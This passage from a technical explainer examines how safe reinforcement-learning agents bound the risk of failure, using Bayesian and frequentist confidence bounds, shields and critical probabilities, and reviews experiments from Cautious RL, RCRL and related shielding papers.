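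These figures assume the designer chose beforehand to have the robot continue by retreating. If the robot instead picks whichever action at the edge has the lower bound, the bound on advancing must hold too. Sharing the 10 per cent error rate among three bounds raises the result after 20 tries to 0.23, but leaves it at about 0.08 after 200 tries.

### Several steps: approximating the variance

Mitta and colleagues carry the Bayesian mean and variance through the steps instead. Once the continuation policy is fixed, the failure probability is a polynomial in the transition probabilities. On the walkway it is simply the probability of reaching the edge times the probability of falling during the retreat. The agent replaces this polynomial with a straight-line approximation around the expected probabilities, a first-order Taylor expansion. Statisticians call this the delta method. The variance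 of the risk is then approximately

V ≈ Σ (∂F/∂p_j)(∂F/∂p_k) · Cov(p_j, p_k)

where the sum runs over all pairs of next states j and k of the same action in the same state, and then over all states and actions. The derivative ∂F/∂p_j measures how much the risk would change if the probability p_j changed slightly. Pairs from different actions drop out because the agent's beliefs about them are independent.

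With uniform priors and 20 tries, the expected probabilities are 0.864 for reaching the edge and 0.091 for falling, with variances of 0.0051 and 0.0036. The approximate mean risk is their product, 0.079. Its variance is

0.091² × 0.0051 + 0.864² × 0.0036 = 0.0027

which is a standard deviation of 0.052. Retreating accounts for about 98 per cent of this variance, so more practice at retreating would tighten the bound far more than more outer steps would.

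At 90 per cent confidence, Cantelli's inequality adds three standard deviations to the mean, which gives a bound of 0.235. After 200 tries the mean is 0.049, the standard deviation is 0.014 and the bound is 0.092. As with the interval method, the robot is allowed to take the outer step only in the second case. At 95 per cent confidence, though, the second bound would be 0.111 and the robot would still not be allowed to take it.

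Over longer horizons the two methods can diverge. The interval method assumes that every estimate is wrong in the harmful direction at once. The delta method adds variances, so independent errors partly cancel. Suppose a path of 25 steps uses 25 different actions, each with a small and equally uncertain risk. The interval method's margin is about 25 times the margin for one action, while the delta method's is only about five times as large. (If the agent repeats the same action in the same state 25 times, a single error affects every step, and both margins grow about 25 times.)

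The delta method gives a smaller margin but a weaker guarantee. Cantelli's inequality is guaranteed to hold when the mean and variance are exact, as they are for a single transition under a given prior. Over several steps, the mean and variance are both approximations. On the walkway, the variance formula omits only the product of the two individual variances, and including it would raise the standard deviation by less than half a per cent. A long calculation omits many more terms, and Mitta and colleagues do not bound the resulting error for a finite amount of data.

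The convergence theorem holds if the agent visits every reachable state and tries every action there infinitely often. Under this condition, the estimated risk converges to the true risk, and the error divided by the estimated standard deviation approaches a standard normal distribution. Watkins and Dayan's proof for Q-learning uses the same condition. The condition is hard to reconcile with an algorithm designed to keep the agent away from some actions, because the agent may try those actions too rarely for their estimates to get close to the limit in which the theorem applies.

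Not every method of estimating intervals has a finite-data guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues tested three ways of estimating the model, and only the one based on Hoeffding's inequality has such a guarantee. It needs more data than the others, and its estimates were sometimes too imprecise for the shield to certify actions. By default, including in the horizon experiments, they used the linearly updating intervals of Suilen and colleagues. This method starts from a prior interval whose strength is given as a number of imaginary tries, and takes a weighted average of each end with the observed frequency. If the observed frequency lies within the prior interval, an interval with a strength of 10 shrinks to 10/(10 + N) of its original width after N tries.

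These intervals narrow faster than sampling error shrinks. After 10,000 tries, an interval that began as 0 to 1 is about 0.001 wide, but the observed frequency of a fifty-fifty outcome typically differs from the true probability by 0.005, so the interval will usually exclude the true probability. However, these intervals can widen again when new data contradict them, which is useful in an environment that changes, whereas Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the probabilities stay the same.

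### Many bounds at once

In a larger environment the agent needs far more than two bounds. The grid of 400 squares from the earlier example has 10,000 transitions, each with its own bound. If each bound has 95 per cent confidence, up to 500 could be wrong on average. An agent that searches for permitted actions is likely to find some of the wrong ones, because a bound that is too low makes an action look safe.

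The usual remedy is the union bound. The probability that at least one of m bounds is wrong is at most the sum of their error rates, so the agent gives each bound an error rate of δ/m. This works even if the errors are related to one another. (The error rate is what the agent must divide. The formula that Suilen and colleagues print divides the width of the interval instead, which makes the intervals too narrow for the guarantee they state.)

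The number of tries needed to reach a given bound grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of transitions. For 10,000 transitions and a joint confidence of 95 per cent, each bound has an error rate of 0.000005. After 100 tries without a failure, the Clopper-Pearson bound is then 0.115, compared with 0.030 for a single transition at 95 per cent confidence, and the agent needs about 407 tries without a failure to get back to 0.030. Hoeffding's bound roughly doubles, from 0.122 to 0.247.

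Meggendorfer and colleagues use the structure of the problem to reduce the number of bounds. An action with one possible outcome needs no estimate, and an action with two needs only one because the probabilities sum to 1. The agent can also leave out transitions that don't affect the chance of reaching the states in question. Combined with better statistical methods, these reductions cut the number of samples by up to a factor of 100 in their experiments.

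### Checking the bound again and again

A subtler error arises when an agent recomputes its bounds as data arrive and permits an action as soon as its bound falls below the limit. The frequentist guarantees above hold only for a number of tries chosen in advance.

Suppose an action's true failure probability is exactly 0.10 and the agent computes a 95 per cent Clopper-Pearson bound after every try. The bound drops below 0.10 if there are no failures in the first 29 tries, at most one in the first 46, at most two in the first 61, or at most three in the first 76. Each of these has a probability of just under 5 per cent, but the probability that at least one of them happens is about 10 per cent. The agent is therefore about twice as likely to wrongly accept the action as the stated confidence suggests, and further checks increase that probability.

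*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves that for the usual kinds of interval, including Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson, there are transition probabilities and error rates for which an agent that checks forever is certain to compute a wrong interval eventually. Kueffner and colleagues also found that several published algorithms for analysing unknown MDPs had reused the same confidence at every check, which invalidated the proofs for those algorithms. Brorholt and colleagues divide the error rate of their Hoeffding intervals among the transitions but not among the updates of the shield, so their guarantee does not cover all the updates together.

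Checking only once does not always solve the problem, because the number of tries can itself depend on the outcomes. Cautious agents stop trying an action after an early failure and keep trying it if it goes well.

One remedy is to divide the error rate among the checks as well. The agent might allow an error rate of 6δ/(π²i²) at check number i, because these rates add up to δ over infinitely many checks. If the agent checks after every try and sees no failures in 100 tries, its Clopper-Pearson bound is then 0.119 instead of 0.030.

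A confidence sequence is a less wasteful remedy. It is a series of bounds U_1, U_2, … that are all correct together with the stated probability. The definitions differ only in the position of a few words:

- Ordinary bound: for every n, Pr(p ≤ U_n) ≥ 1 − δ
- Confidence sequence: Pr(for every n, p ≤ U_n) ≥ 1 − δ

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that such a guarantee still holds under continuous monitoring and when the decision to stop depends on the data. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) extends the approach to counts with several possible outcomes, the kind of data visit counts provide.

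One of the confidence sequences that Kueffner and colleagues use gives an upper bound of 1 − (δ/(n + 1))^(1/n) after n tries without a failure. After 100 tries, this bound is 0.073 at 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), while an ordinary bound is 0.030. The agent would need about 290 tries for the sequence to give 0.030, but it can check its data at any time without invalidating the bound.

Kueffner and colleagues report that their methods needed, on average, one-fiftieth as many samples as an earlier baseline method. They analysed models in simulation, where the program could restart at will and visit unsafe states. A real robot would also benefit from tighter bounds, but it cannot choose its samples as freely.

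Repeated checking does not change the Bayesian meaning of 95 per cent, because the agent's belief depends on the outcomes it has seen, not on how often it checks them. But an agent that acts as soon as its posterior bound drops below the limit loses the frequentist guarantee of being right 95 per cent of the time for every true value of p.

### Transitions the agent has never seen

An action may also lead to a state the agent has never visited. The upper bound on a single outcome still applies. For example, 100 tries without reaching a particular state give a bound of 0.030 on the chance of reaching it. But a calculation over several steps must also include the risk of failure from that state onward. If the agent does not know which states can come next, it has to allow for all of them.

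Suilen and colleagues, like Brorholt and colleagues, avoid the problem by assuming that the agent knows which transitions are possible. This is reasonable for a robot on a grid that can move only to neighbouring squares, but it is a stronger assumption where a worn motor or a gust of wind might send a machine to a state its designer did not list.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) also considers an agent that does not know which transitions are possible. It assumes instead that every possible transition has at least a known probability, p_min. The agent adds up the lower bounds on the probabilities of all the next states it has seen. If the total exceeds 1 − p_min, any unseen next state would have a probability below p_min, so the agent can conclude, at its chosen confidence level, that it has seen every possible next state.

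The number of tries the agent needs to reach this conclusion depends on the action. With p_min at 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, an action that always leads to the same state passes the test after 299 tries. An action that leads to two states equally often needs about 38,000, because the sampling errors in the two lower bounds add up. By a direct argument, 757 tries are enough, because at most 100 next states can have a probability of 0.01 or more, and after that many tries the chance of having missed any of them is below 5 per cent.

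Not knowing the possible transitions also increases the number of bounds, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues divide the error rate among all combinations of state, action and next state. For the 400-square grid, this raises the number of bounds from 10,000 to 800,000 and the Clopper-Pearson bound for 100 tries without a failure from 0.115 to 0.153.

Without either assumption, no finite amount of data can support a guarantee over an unlimited number of steps. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of a coin whose chance of eventually landing heads is 1 if heads is possible at all and 0 if it is not. Any finite run of tails is consistent with both cases. A finite horizon makes the problem manageable, because an unseen transition with a probability of one in a million adds at most about one in 10,000 to the risk over 100 steps.

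### Shields built from estimates and from bounds

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested whether these allowances for error matter in practice. They drew samples from a simulator for every state and action, built a shield from the data, and then trained an agent under that shield. The number of samples per state-action pair ranged from 10 to 20,000. They compared four shields:

- one computed from the true transition probabilities
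- one computed from point estimates, with no allowance for error
- a robust shield that knew which transitions were possible
- a robust shield that knew only p_min

For both robust shields they used Clopper-Pearson intervals with a joint confidence of 95 per cent and the worst-case recursion. (They also let the permitted risk depend on how much the agent had already used up, a mechanism discussed later.)

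The six environments were two versions each of three tasks. In one task the agent managed the data buffer of a media stream. In another it crossed a grid of 225 squares containing bombs, and slipped in a random direction on 10 per cent of its moves. In the third it collected coins in a small Pacman maze. The permitted probability of violating the safety rule was 0.05 in the standard version of Pacman and 0.5 in the version where the agent's moves sometimes went wrong.

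The robust shields met the required safety level wherever Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could construct them. With few samples, they sometimes could not construct one, because the intervals were so wide that no policy was certain to be safe enough. In other cases the agents were safer than required but earned less reward. As the number of samples grew, the intervals narrowed and the reward approached that of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

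Agents under the point-estimate shield often earned high rewards from the start, but at small and moderate sample sizes they frequently missed the required safety level. A similar problem had occurred with Moldovan and Abbeel's rover. A shield built on point estimates is right about as often as the estimates err on the safe side, which they often fail to do when there are few samples.

The safety measurements are rough because each evaluation consisted of only 15 episodes, although Hamel-De le Court and colleagues averaged the results over three training runs. If none of the 15 episodes has a violation, the Clopper-Pearson formula gives an upper bound of 0.18 on the probability of a violation, at 95 per cent confidence. This is well above the limit of 0.05 set for Pacman, so the proof is better evidence of safety in Pacman than any single evaluation. The failures of the point-estimate shield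 are easier to establish, because it takes fewer episodes to show that violations are common than to show that they are rare.

The experiment also separates data collection from the problem of staying safe. The simulator could start from any state and try any action, so sampling caused no accidents, and the number of samples did not depend on the outcomes. For the Pacman maze, even a simplified model that ignored the coins had 4,624 states. At 20,000 samples per state-action pair, that is more than 92 million samples for each available action.

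## The critical probability and the actions it permits

The designer sets the critical probability, p_crit, before learning starts. The permitted-action set of a state contains every action whose upper bound lies below it:

A_p(s) = {a : U_H(s, a) < p_crit}

The inequality is strict, so a limit of zero permits nothing. Because the bounds depend on the data, the set of permitted actions can change while the limit stays the same, as it did on the walkway when more data brought the outer step's bound below 0.10.

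Cautious RL, the 2020 algorithm of Hasanbeig and colleagues, applies this rule at every step, but its bound is not a confidence bound.

### From counts to an action

Cautious RL combines ordinary Q-learning with a second learner that estimates risk and limits which actions the Q-learner can choose. The designer writes the task as a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, such as "eventually reach the target and never enter an unsafe state". The algorithm translates the formula into an automaton that tracks progress through the task, and the agent earns a reward when the automaton reaches a state that counts towards completion.

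For the risk estimates, the agent keeps two kinds of count. Ψ(s, a) records how often it has tried action a in state s, and ψ(s, a, s′) records how often s′ followed. The estimated transition probability is their ratio:

P(s′ | s, a) = ψ(s, a, s′) / Ψ(s, a)

Ψ starts at 1, to avoid division by zero, and ψ starts at 0. The first try raises Ψ to 2, and the algorithm then sets ψ for the observed next state to 2 as well, so the ratio ψ/Ψ is 1. Each later try adds 1 to Ψ and 1 to the ψ of the observed next state, so the first outcome always counts double. If the robot tries to retreat from the edge of the walkway three times and falls only on the third, its estimate of the chance of a fall is 1/4. If it falls only on the first, the estimate is 2/4.

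Before the first try, the ratio is zero for every next state, so it can't serve as a model. The agent therefore starts with a belief about its own movements, which may be wrong. In the grid experiment described below, it believes that every move takes it to the intended cell.

The agent then calculates the chance of staying safe, working backwards from the horizon:

u_H(x) = 1 if x is a visible safe state, and 0 otherwise

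u_k(x) = min Σ P(x′ | x, b) · u_{k+1}(x′), for k = H − 1, …, 0

U_H(s, a) = 1 − Σ P(s′ | s, a) · u_0(s′)

Because the minimum is over all actions b, this is the worst continuation policy. The calculation covers only the area whose labels the agent can see, so it stays small even in a large environment.

As printed, these formulas cover H + 1 steps. The extra step matters at the start of learning, when H equals the observation radius. Suppose the radius is two cells and the agent stands in open ground with no danger nearby. A move followed by two more in the same direction takes it three cells away, where everything counts as a failure. If the agent believes that its moves always succeed, every move has a computed risk of 1 and only staying put has a risk of 0. The agent would therefore stay in place until H shrank. The problem would disappear if H included the assessed action, and the published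 experiments may well have counted steps that way.

Having computed the risks, the agent forms the permitted-action set and sorts it from least to most risky. It considers only the first κ actions on the list. From these it takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − r_p · U_H(s, a)

where r_p sets the weight of risk against reward. If two open actions have Q-values of 0.60 and 0.50 and risks of 0.30 and 0.05, a weight of 1 gives them scores of 0.30 and 0.45, and the agent takes the second. Risk therefore enters the choice twice, first as a limit and then as a penalty. After acting, the agent updates the counts and the Q-value.

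Both κ and H depend on how often the agent has visited the state. At the first visit κ is 1, so the agent must take the least risky permitted action, regardless of reward. As visits accumulate, κ grows until the agent can choose any permitted action, while H shrinks from the observation radius to 1. Hasanbeig and colleagues allow both to change in jumps, so κ and H can reach their final values after a finite number of visits.

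Shortening the horizon is an odd way to make the agent less cautious as it gains experience, because better estimates of the transition probabilities make a long calculation more trustworthy, and a danger three steps away doesn't shrink with repeated visits. The shorter horizon does offset the worst-case assumption, which inflates the computed risk more with each step it covers. But it also leaves out delayed dangers when the agent may finally have enough data to detect them.

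### In what sense U_H is an upper bound

U_H is an upper bound only over the agent's later choices. It does not account for sampling error, because the probabilities in the formula are point estimates.

After a single try, the agent treats the outcome it saw as certain. Suppose that advancing along the edge causes a fall 20 per cent of the time. Four robots in five will survive their first attempt and estimate the immediate risk as zero. The estimate stays at zero until the first fall, so the agent gets no warning of that fall from its counts. If the first fall happens on try n, where n is above 1, the estimate jumps to 1/(n + 1). A limit of 0.10 therefore rules out the action only if the first fall comes by the ninth try. A robot that first falls on its tenth try has an estimate of 1/11 and may keep advancing.

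Overestimating a risk is harder to undo than underestimating it. If retreating has a true risk of 5 per cent, one robot in 20 falls the first time it tries. It then estimates the risk as 1, so it is not permitted to retreat again and cannot correct the estimate. A 95 per cent upper confidence bound would also be close to 1 after one try, whatever the outcome, because one try provides very little evidence.

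Assuming the worst continuation makes up for some of this. In a grid where the agent believes that it never slips, it expects to enter an unsafe cell only by choosing to. A cell next to an unsafe one still looks risky, because the agent could step across. At first, all of the agent's caution comes from these imagined moves.

### Why 0.82 is stricter than it looks

In the grid experiment, Hasanbeig and colleagues set the critical probability to 0.82. The rule can tolerate such a high chance of disaster because most of the computed risk would arise only if the agent chose dangerous actions.

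In this example, a robot moves as intended 85 per cent of the time and otherwise lands at random in one of five cells, its own or one of the four next to it. It therefore reaches the intended cell with probability 0.88 and each of the other four with probability 0.03. A long row of unsafe cells lies along one side of the grid, and the robot has learned the movement probabilities correctly. The table compares the risk over two steps, which the printed formula covers when H = 1, with the risk under the safest continuation.

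| Action | Worst continuation | Safest continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Step from the second row into the row beside the danger | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Walk along the row beside the danger | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Step back from the danger | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Step into the danger | 0.96 | 0.88 |

A limit of 0.82 lets the robot approach the unsafe row but not walk alongside it, so the robot has to step back. A limit of 0.05 on the safest-continuation risk would lead to the same decisions. A limit of 0.10 on the worst-continuation risk would forbid even the step back.

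The value still depended on knowledge that a real agent would lack. Hasanbeig and colleagues say they chose 0.82 for exposition, because it was close to the agent's 0.85 chance of moving as intended. They add that the limit should be conservative when the environment is unknown.

### The experiments of 2020

The grid had 400 cells, and the robot could move in four directions or stay still. To reach the target, it had to cross a bridge with unsafe cells around it. It could read labels up to two cells away, but initially did not know that it might slip. The second test was a Pacman maze with two pieces of food and four ghosts, which chased the player on 90 per cent of their moves and moved at random on the rest. The maze had more than 80,000 states, and the game began from a position in which the ghosts were likely to catch the player.

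| Task | Episodes | Failures without the restriction | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid | 500 | 36.48% | 0% |
| Pacman | 20,000 | 52.69% | 10.77% |

In the grid, learning also took fewer episodes with the restriction, 170 against 500.

The zero is a striking result, and a slightly puzzling one. Hasanbeig and colleagues describe the bridge as carrying a high risk of slipping into an unsafe state. If each crossing had included just one step beside an unsafe cell, with a 3 per cent chance of slipping into it, the probability of 500 crossings without a failure would be less than one in a million. The robot must have found a route that kept clear of the edge almost all the time. (The other grid figure cannot be a simple count, since 36.48 per cent of 500 is 182.4, and is presumably an average over several runs.)

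The text and the table give results for Pacman that cannot both be true of the same experiment. According to the text, the agent without the restriction needed 80,000 episodes to win for the first time. According to the table, it won 47.31 per cent of 20,000 episodes, or about 9,460. The table is more detailed, but the conflict is a reason not to rely on the exact figures. Hasanbeig and colleagues also do not give the critical probability for Pacman or the schedules for κ and H, so it is unclear how much each part of the algorithm contributed.

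Even at face value, a failure rate of 10.77 per cent shows that the restriction reduces accidents but does not eliminate them. The results come from two small simulated tasks and compare Cautious RL only with unrestricted learning, so they cannot show whether a proper confidence bound would have done better.

### Absolute and relative limits

Cautious RL uses an absolute limit, the same number in every state. A relative limit compares each action with the safest one available. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, permit an action if

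δ · risk(a) ≤ lowest risk in that state

where δ lies between 0 and 1 and the risk assumes the safest continuation. With δ = 1 the agent may take only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it may take any. A value of 0.5 permits up to twice the lowest risk. At the edge of the walkway, where the observed risks are 0.05 for retreating and 0.20 for advancing, that leaves only the retreat.

The set is never empty under this rule, because the safest action always passes. However, the rule does not account for how large the risks are. With δ at 0.5, it forbids an action with a risk of 0.003 if another has a risk of 0.001, but permits one with a risk of 0.9 if the lowest available risk is 0.6. When the safest action has no risk, any δ above zero forbids every action that has some risk.

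Jansen and colleagues also discuss an absolute limit. They would combine it with the worst continuation, as Cautious RL does, so that the limit holds whatever the agent does later. They object that such a limit may become too restrictive or leave a state with no permitted action. They also suggest loosening overly strict shields through "iterative weakening". If the agent stops making progress, the shield lowers δ a little, then restores the old value when progress resumes. This helps a stuck agent, but it also lets the agent take more risk where the task is hard.

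Jansen and colleagues tested relative shields with weakening in Pacman, over 300 training episodes and with a horizon of ten steps. They built the model of the ghosts by watching them in smaller mazes. In a 9 by 7 maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won from 4 to 84 per cent. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the share rose only from 1 to 7 per cent. With four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, though its average score improved from −129 to 340. Jansen and colleagues explain that ten steps are too few to foresee being surrounded by several ghosts.

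Heck and colleagues criticize relative limits because they are hard to tune and guarantee no particular level of safety. But they also prove that no shield can always block unacceptable agents while allowing all acceptable ones. Suppose an agent is sent at random to one of two rooms, with equal probability. Each room has a safe action and one that is certain to end in failure, and the acceptable failure probability is 0.5. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one room, whichever room that is, is acceptable, but one that would take it in both is not. When an agent chooses the fatal action in one room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the other, so it must either block some acceptable agents or let the unacceptable one through.

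### When the set is empty

An absolute limit needs a fallback rule for states where every action exceeds it. For example, after 20 tries of each action at the edge of the walkway, the 95 per cent Clopper-Pearson bounds are 0.22 for retreating and 0.40 for advancing, so a limit of 0.10 permits neither. On a slippery bridge one cell wide, the robot from the table above would have a two-step computed risk of about 0.92 for going forward, going back or standing still, so even a limit of 0.82 would permit none of them. If the formula covered only the assessed action, the risk of going forward would be 0.06.

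The published algorithm for Cautious RL selects the best action from the permitted set and has no step for when that set is empty. Könighofer and colleagues list the usual remedies. The agent can take a predefined emergency action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. The designer can also relax the safety requirement.

Taking the safest action when no action is permitted has the advantage of matching the safest continuation policy. A risk calculated under that policy already accounts for what the agent will do in states where no action is permitted. It does not account for a predefined action such as braking, unless the calculation also assumes that the agent will brake in those states.

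Brorholt and colleagues use a slightly looser rule. If no action meets the limit of 0.05, their shield permits every action whose chance of staying safe is within 0.01 of the best available. This leaves the agent some choice among actions of nearly equal risk.

They also measured how often the shield used this fallback rule. The shield recomputed its model every 1,000 episodes. Before the first update it relied mostly on the fallback, because with no data every action looked too dangerous. In four of the five simulated worlds, the normal limit took over after one or two updates, except sometimes with Hoeffding intervals. In the fifth, the aircraft encounter, the shield still used the fallback most of the time, because the other plane moved at random and its behaviour took more data to learn. The final policies in that world failed in 8.3 per cent of episodes.

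While the fallback applies, the critical probability does not limit the agent's actions. The agent takes the best action it can find, even if the risk is 0.5. A shield's reported limit of 0.05 therefore means little unless readers also know how often the fallback applies.

A fallback based on upper bounds also favours familiar actions over safe ones. In the aircraft world, the agent found a mediocre route early on and flew it often, which narrowed the intervals along it. Rarely tried alternatives kept wide intervals and high upper bounds, so the shield kept the agent on that route. Brorholt and colleagues compared this pessimistic shield with an optimistic one, which uses the lowest risk consistent with the data. If an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, the pessimistic shield blocks the action and the optimistic one permits it. In the aircraft world,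 the pessimistic shields did not lead to safer final policies than the optimistic ones.

### Permitted actions from a fixed dataset

The same rule works in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent does not explore. It learns from a record of past behaviour and acts only once its policy is finished. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build an interval MDP from such a record and use it to decide which actions the learned policy may contain.

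They call an action θ-safe if an agent that takes it, and then acts as safely as possible, has a probability above 1 − θ of reaching a target state without first entering an unsafe one, even under the worst transition probabilities within the intervals. The θ-safe actions are thus a permitted-action set with θ as the critical probability, but failure is defined differently. There is no horizon, and an agent that never reaches a target state counts as having failed, even if it never enters an unsafe state.

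The intervals use Hoeffding's inequality and divide a total error rate of 10 per cent among all transitions. The main theorem guarantees, with at least 90 per cent confidence, that every action the shield permits is also θ-safe in the real environment. This holds only if the agent knows which transitions are possible and every state has at least one θ-safe action. If a state has none, the theorem no longer applies, and the shield permits the action closest to the limit and any others within a small margin of that action.

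The guarantee is weaker for small datasets because Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency, while Galesloot and colleagues centre each interval on an estimate that includes imaginary counts. For two of the benchmarks, they add four imaginary observations of each outcome, so if an action with two possible outcomes is tried 20 times without a failure, its interval is centred on 4/28, or 0.14, instead of 0. This makes the method more cautious when failures are rare and less cautious when they are common. The effect fades as data accumulate.

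They tested the shield on four simulated tasks, adding it to two existing offline algorithms. SPIBB imitates the policy that produced the data wherever that data is sparse, and DUIPI subtracts a penalty from the value of actions with uncertain outcomes. They set θ to 0.01 for a Pacman maze with 117,649 states and to 0.2 for the three smaller tasks. They ran 1,000 experiments for each setting and report both the average performance and the average of the worst ten runs.

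The shielded versions generally did better on both measures when there was little data, and the two versions performed similarly when there was plenty. The largest gain was in Pacman, where the worst ten runs with a shield had a higher average than all the runs without one, at every dataset size. On a slippery frozen lake with holes, the shielded policies hardly ever had a negative expected reward, which in these tasks indicates that a policy can enter an unsafe state. With small datasets, they achieved this by avoiding the holes and never reaching the goal.

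It is less clear that the limit itself helped. Even a single Hoeffding bound falls below 0.01 only after about 15,000 tries without a failure, and few if any states in a maze of that size can have had so many. Wherever a ghost might catch the player, the set of permitted actions was probably empty, and the fallback rule would have determined the action. Galesloot and colleagues do not report how often that happened. If this reading is right, the Pacman result is good evidence for ranking actions by their worst-case risk but provides little evidence about the effect of a 0.01 limit.

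### Choosing the number

A designer cannot copy a critical probability from one method to another, because the limits apply to different quantities.

| Method | Quantity that must stay within the limit | Later actions | Allowance for sampling error | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasanbeig and colleagues, grid | risk of leaving the visible safe area within H + 1 steps | worst | none | 0.82 |
| Könighofer and colleagues | risk of an unsafe state within 20 steps | safest | none needed, the model is given | 0, 0.03 or 0.05 |
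| Brorholt and colleagues, default | risk of an unsafe state within 100 steps | safest | intervals | 0.05 |
| Galesloot and colleagues | risk of not reaching the target safely, with no time limit | safest | intervals | 0.01 or 0.2 |

The second row comes from an experiment that shows the effect of the limit when the model is correct. A simulated drone had to deliver a package past buildings while wind pushed it off course 5 per cent of the time. Without a shield, it learned to take the shortest and narrowest path. Limits of 0.03 and 0.05 both led it through the same gap between the buildings, but slightly further from the walls. A limit of zero forced it to fly all the way round, for a lower final reward. The agents with limits of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than either the unshielded agent or the agent with a limit of zero.

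Limits of 0.03 and 0.05 unsurprisingly produced the same path, since changing the limit has an effect only if it moves past the risk of some action that the agent would otherwise choose. When it does, even a small change can open or close a whole route. Hasanbeig and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the safe choice and the best choice with a second grid that offers two ways to the target, and they acknowledge that the critical probability may alter the final policy where the two choices differ.

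The limit must be higher than the risk that the agent cannot avoid, or the agent will choose most of its actions by the fallback rule. If the bounds allow for sampling error, the limit must also be high enough for the agent to meet with the data it is likely to have. With Clopper-Pearson bounds and a limit of 0.01, someone must try each action that carries some risk 299 times without a failure before the rule permits it.

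A fixed limit θ also becomes more permissive as data accumulate. When the intervals are wide, an action passes only if its true risk is far below θ. As they narrow, the rule admits actions with true risks closer to θ. Galesloot and colleagues found that in some tasks the policy that collected the data, once shielded, performed worse as the dataset grew, because some of the newly permitted actions were poor. They found it hard to choose a limit that suited both small and large datasets, so they used the same limit throughout, chosen to work for small datasets.

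## Requiring less confidence as visits accumulate

Risk-aware Cautious RL, or RCRL, keeps the critical probability fixed and changes how confident the agent must be that an action's probability of failure stays within it. The agent needs high confidence when it first reaches a state and less each time it returns. Its predecessor, Cautious RL, instead relaxed its caution by shortening the horizon and letting the agent choose from more of the permitted actions. Mitta and colleagues presented an early version at a 2022 workshop, in *Risk-aware Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Cautious Exploration*, and published the full method at the AAAI conference in February 2024.

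### Two learners

RCRL runs two learners side by side. One is an ordinary Q-learner that estimates reward. Mitta and colleagues call it optimistic, although it adds no bonus for untried actions. The other, which they call pessimistic, keeps a Dirichlet distribution for every action in every state and uses it to estimate risk. Each step goes as follows:

1. For every action, the risk learner computes the expected failure probability over the horizon, assuming that the agent then does whatever it currently believes to be safest.
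2. It approximates the variance of its belief about that probability by the delta method.
3. It looks up the required confidence C(n), where n is the number of times the agent has visited the current state, and uses Cantelli's inequality to compute the bound Φ = mean + √(variance × C(n) / (1 − C(n))).
4. It permits every action whose bound is at most Φ_max, the critical probability.
5. If no action passes, the agent enters "safety mode", in which it may take only the action with the lowest expected risk, or any of several that tie.
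6. The Q-learner picks one of the remaining actions, and both learners update on the result.

For the last choice, Mitta and colleagues suggest the softmax rule, which gives action a the probability

exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/T)

where the sum runs over the actions that remain and T is a positive number called the temperature. If two actions have Q-values of 0.6 and 0.5, the agent takes the first 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.1, and 52 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. When all the Q-values are zero, as they usually are at the start, every action is equally likely. RCRL subtracts no penalty for risk here, so an action that barely passes the limit competes on equal terms with a much safer one.

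In safety mode, which applies in states where the agent could not certify any action, the agent compares only expected risks and ignores their variance. If the prior is worth 99 safe tries and one fall, an action the agent has never tried has an expected one-step risk of 0.01. An action it has tried 200 times with three falls has an expected risk of 4/300, or about 0.013, so the agent picks the untried action.

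### What the falling confidence changes

Mitta and colleagues require C(n) to start below 1, decrease with each visit and approach zero. They give no formula for it, even in their list of experimental settings.

After 20 tries of each action on the walkway, the outer step had an expected two-step risk of 0.079 with a standard deviation of 0.052. The table shows the effect of lowering the required confidence while keeping these data fixed.

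| Required confidence | Standard deviations added | Bound on the outer step | Permitted at a limit of 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3 | 0.235 | no |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.131 | no |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.105 | no |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.096 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0.079 | yes |

Mitta and colleagues require less confidence as visits accumulate because an agent may need to take actions it is less sure about to find the best policy. Early on, it should explore only where it is very confident, but if it kept that standard forever, an action could stay off limits merely for lack of data.

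The schedule mainly affects actions that the agent has seldom tried in states it knows well. It was meant to permit these actions, but their risk estimates are also the least reliable. For an action that the agent tries often, the schedule eventually makes little difference, because the variance shrinks anyway and the bound approaches the expected risk at any fixed confidence.

Because n counts visits to the state, not tries of the action, the rule can come to permit an action the agent has never tried. Suppose the required confidence is C(n) = 9/(n + 10), which starts at 0.90. The margin added to the expected risk is then 3/√(n + 1) standard deviations. If an untried action has five possible outcomes, one of them a fall, and a flat prior over their probabilities, its expected one-step risk is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.163. At a limit of 0.33, the rule blocks the action on the first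 visit and permits it after 14 visits, even if the agent spent all 14 on other actions and learned nothing about this one.

A further problem is that C(n) depends on visits to the middle of the walkway, while nearly all the uncertainty about the outer step comes from what happens when the robot retreats from the edge. Under the same illustrative schedule, the robot could stand still in the middle until n reached about 53, and the rule would then permit the outer step based on only the original 20 tries.

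Basing the schedule on how many times the action itself has been tried would prevent this, but an untried action would then require the highest level of confidence indefinitely, which is the deadlock the schedule is supposed to break. Counting visits to the state is therefore defensible, but the agent then accepts more risk because time has passed, even without new evidence.

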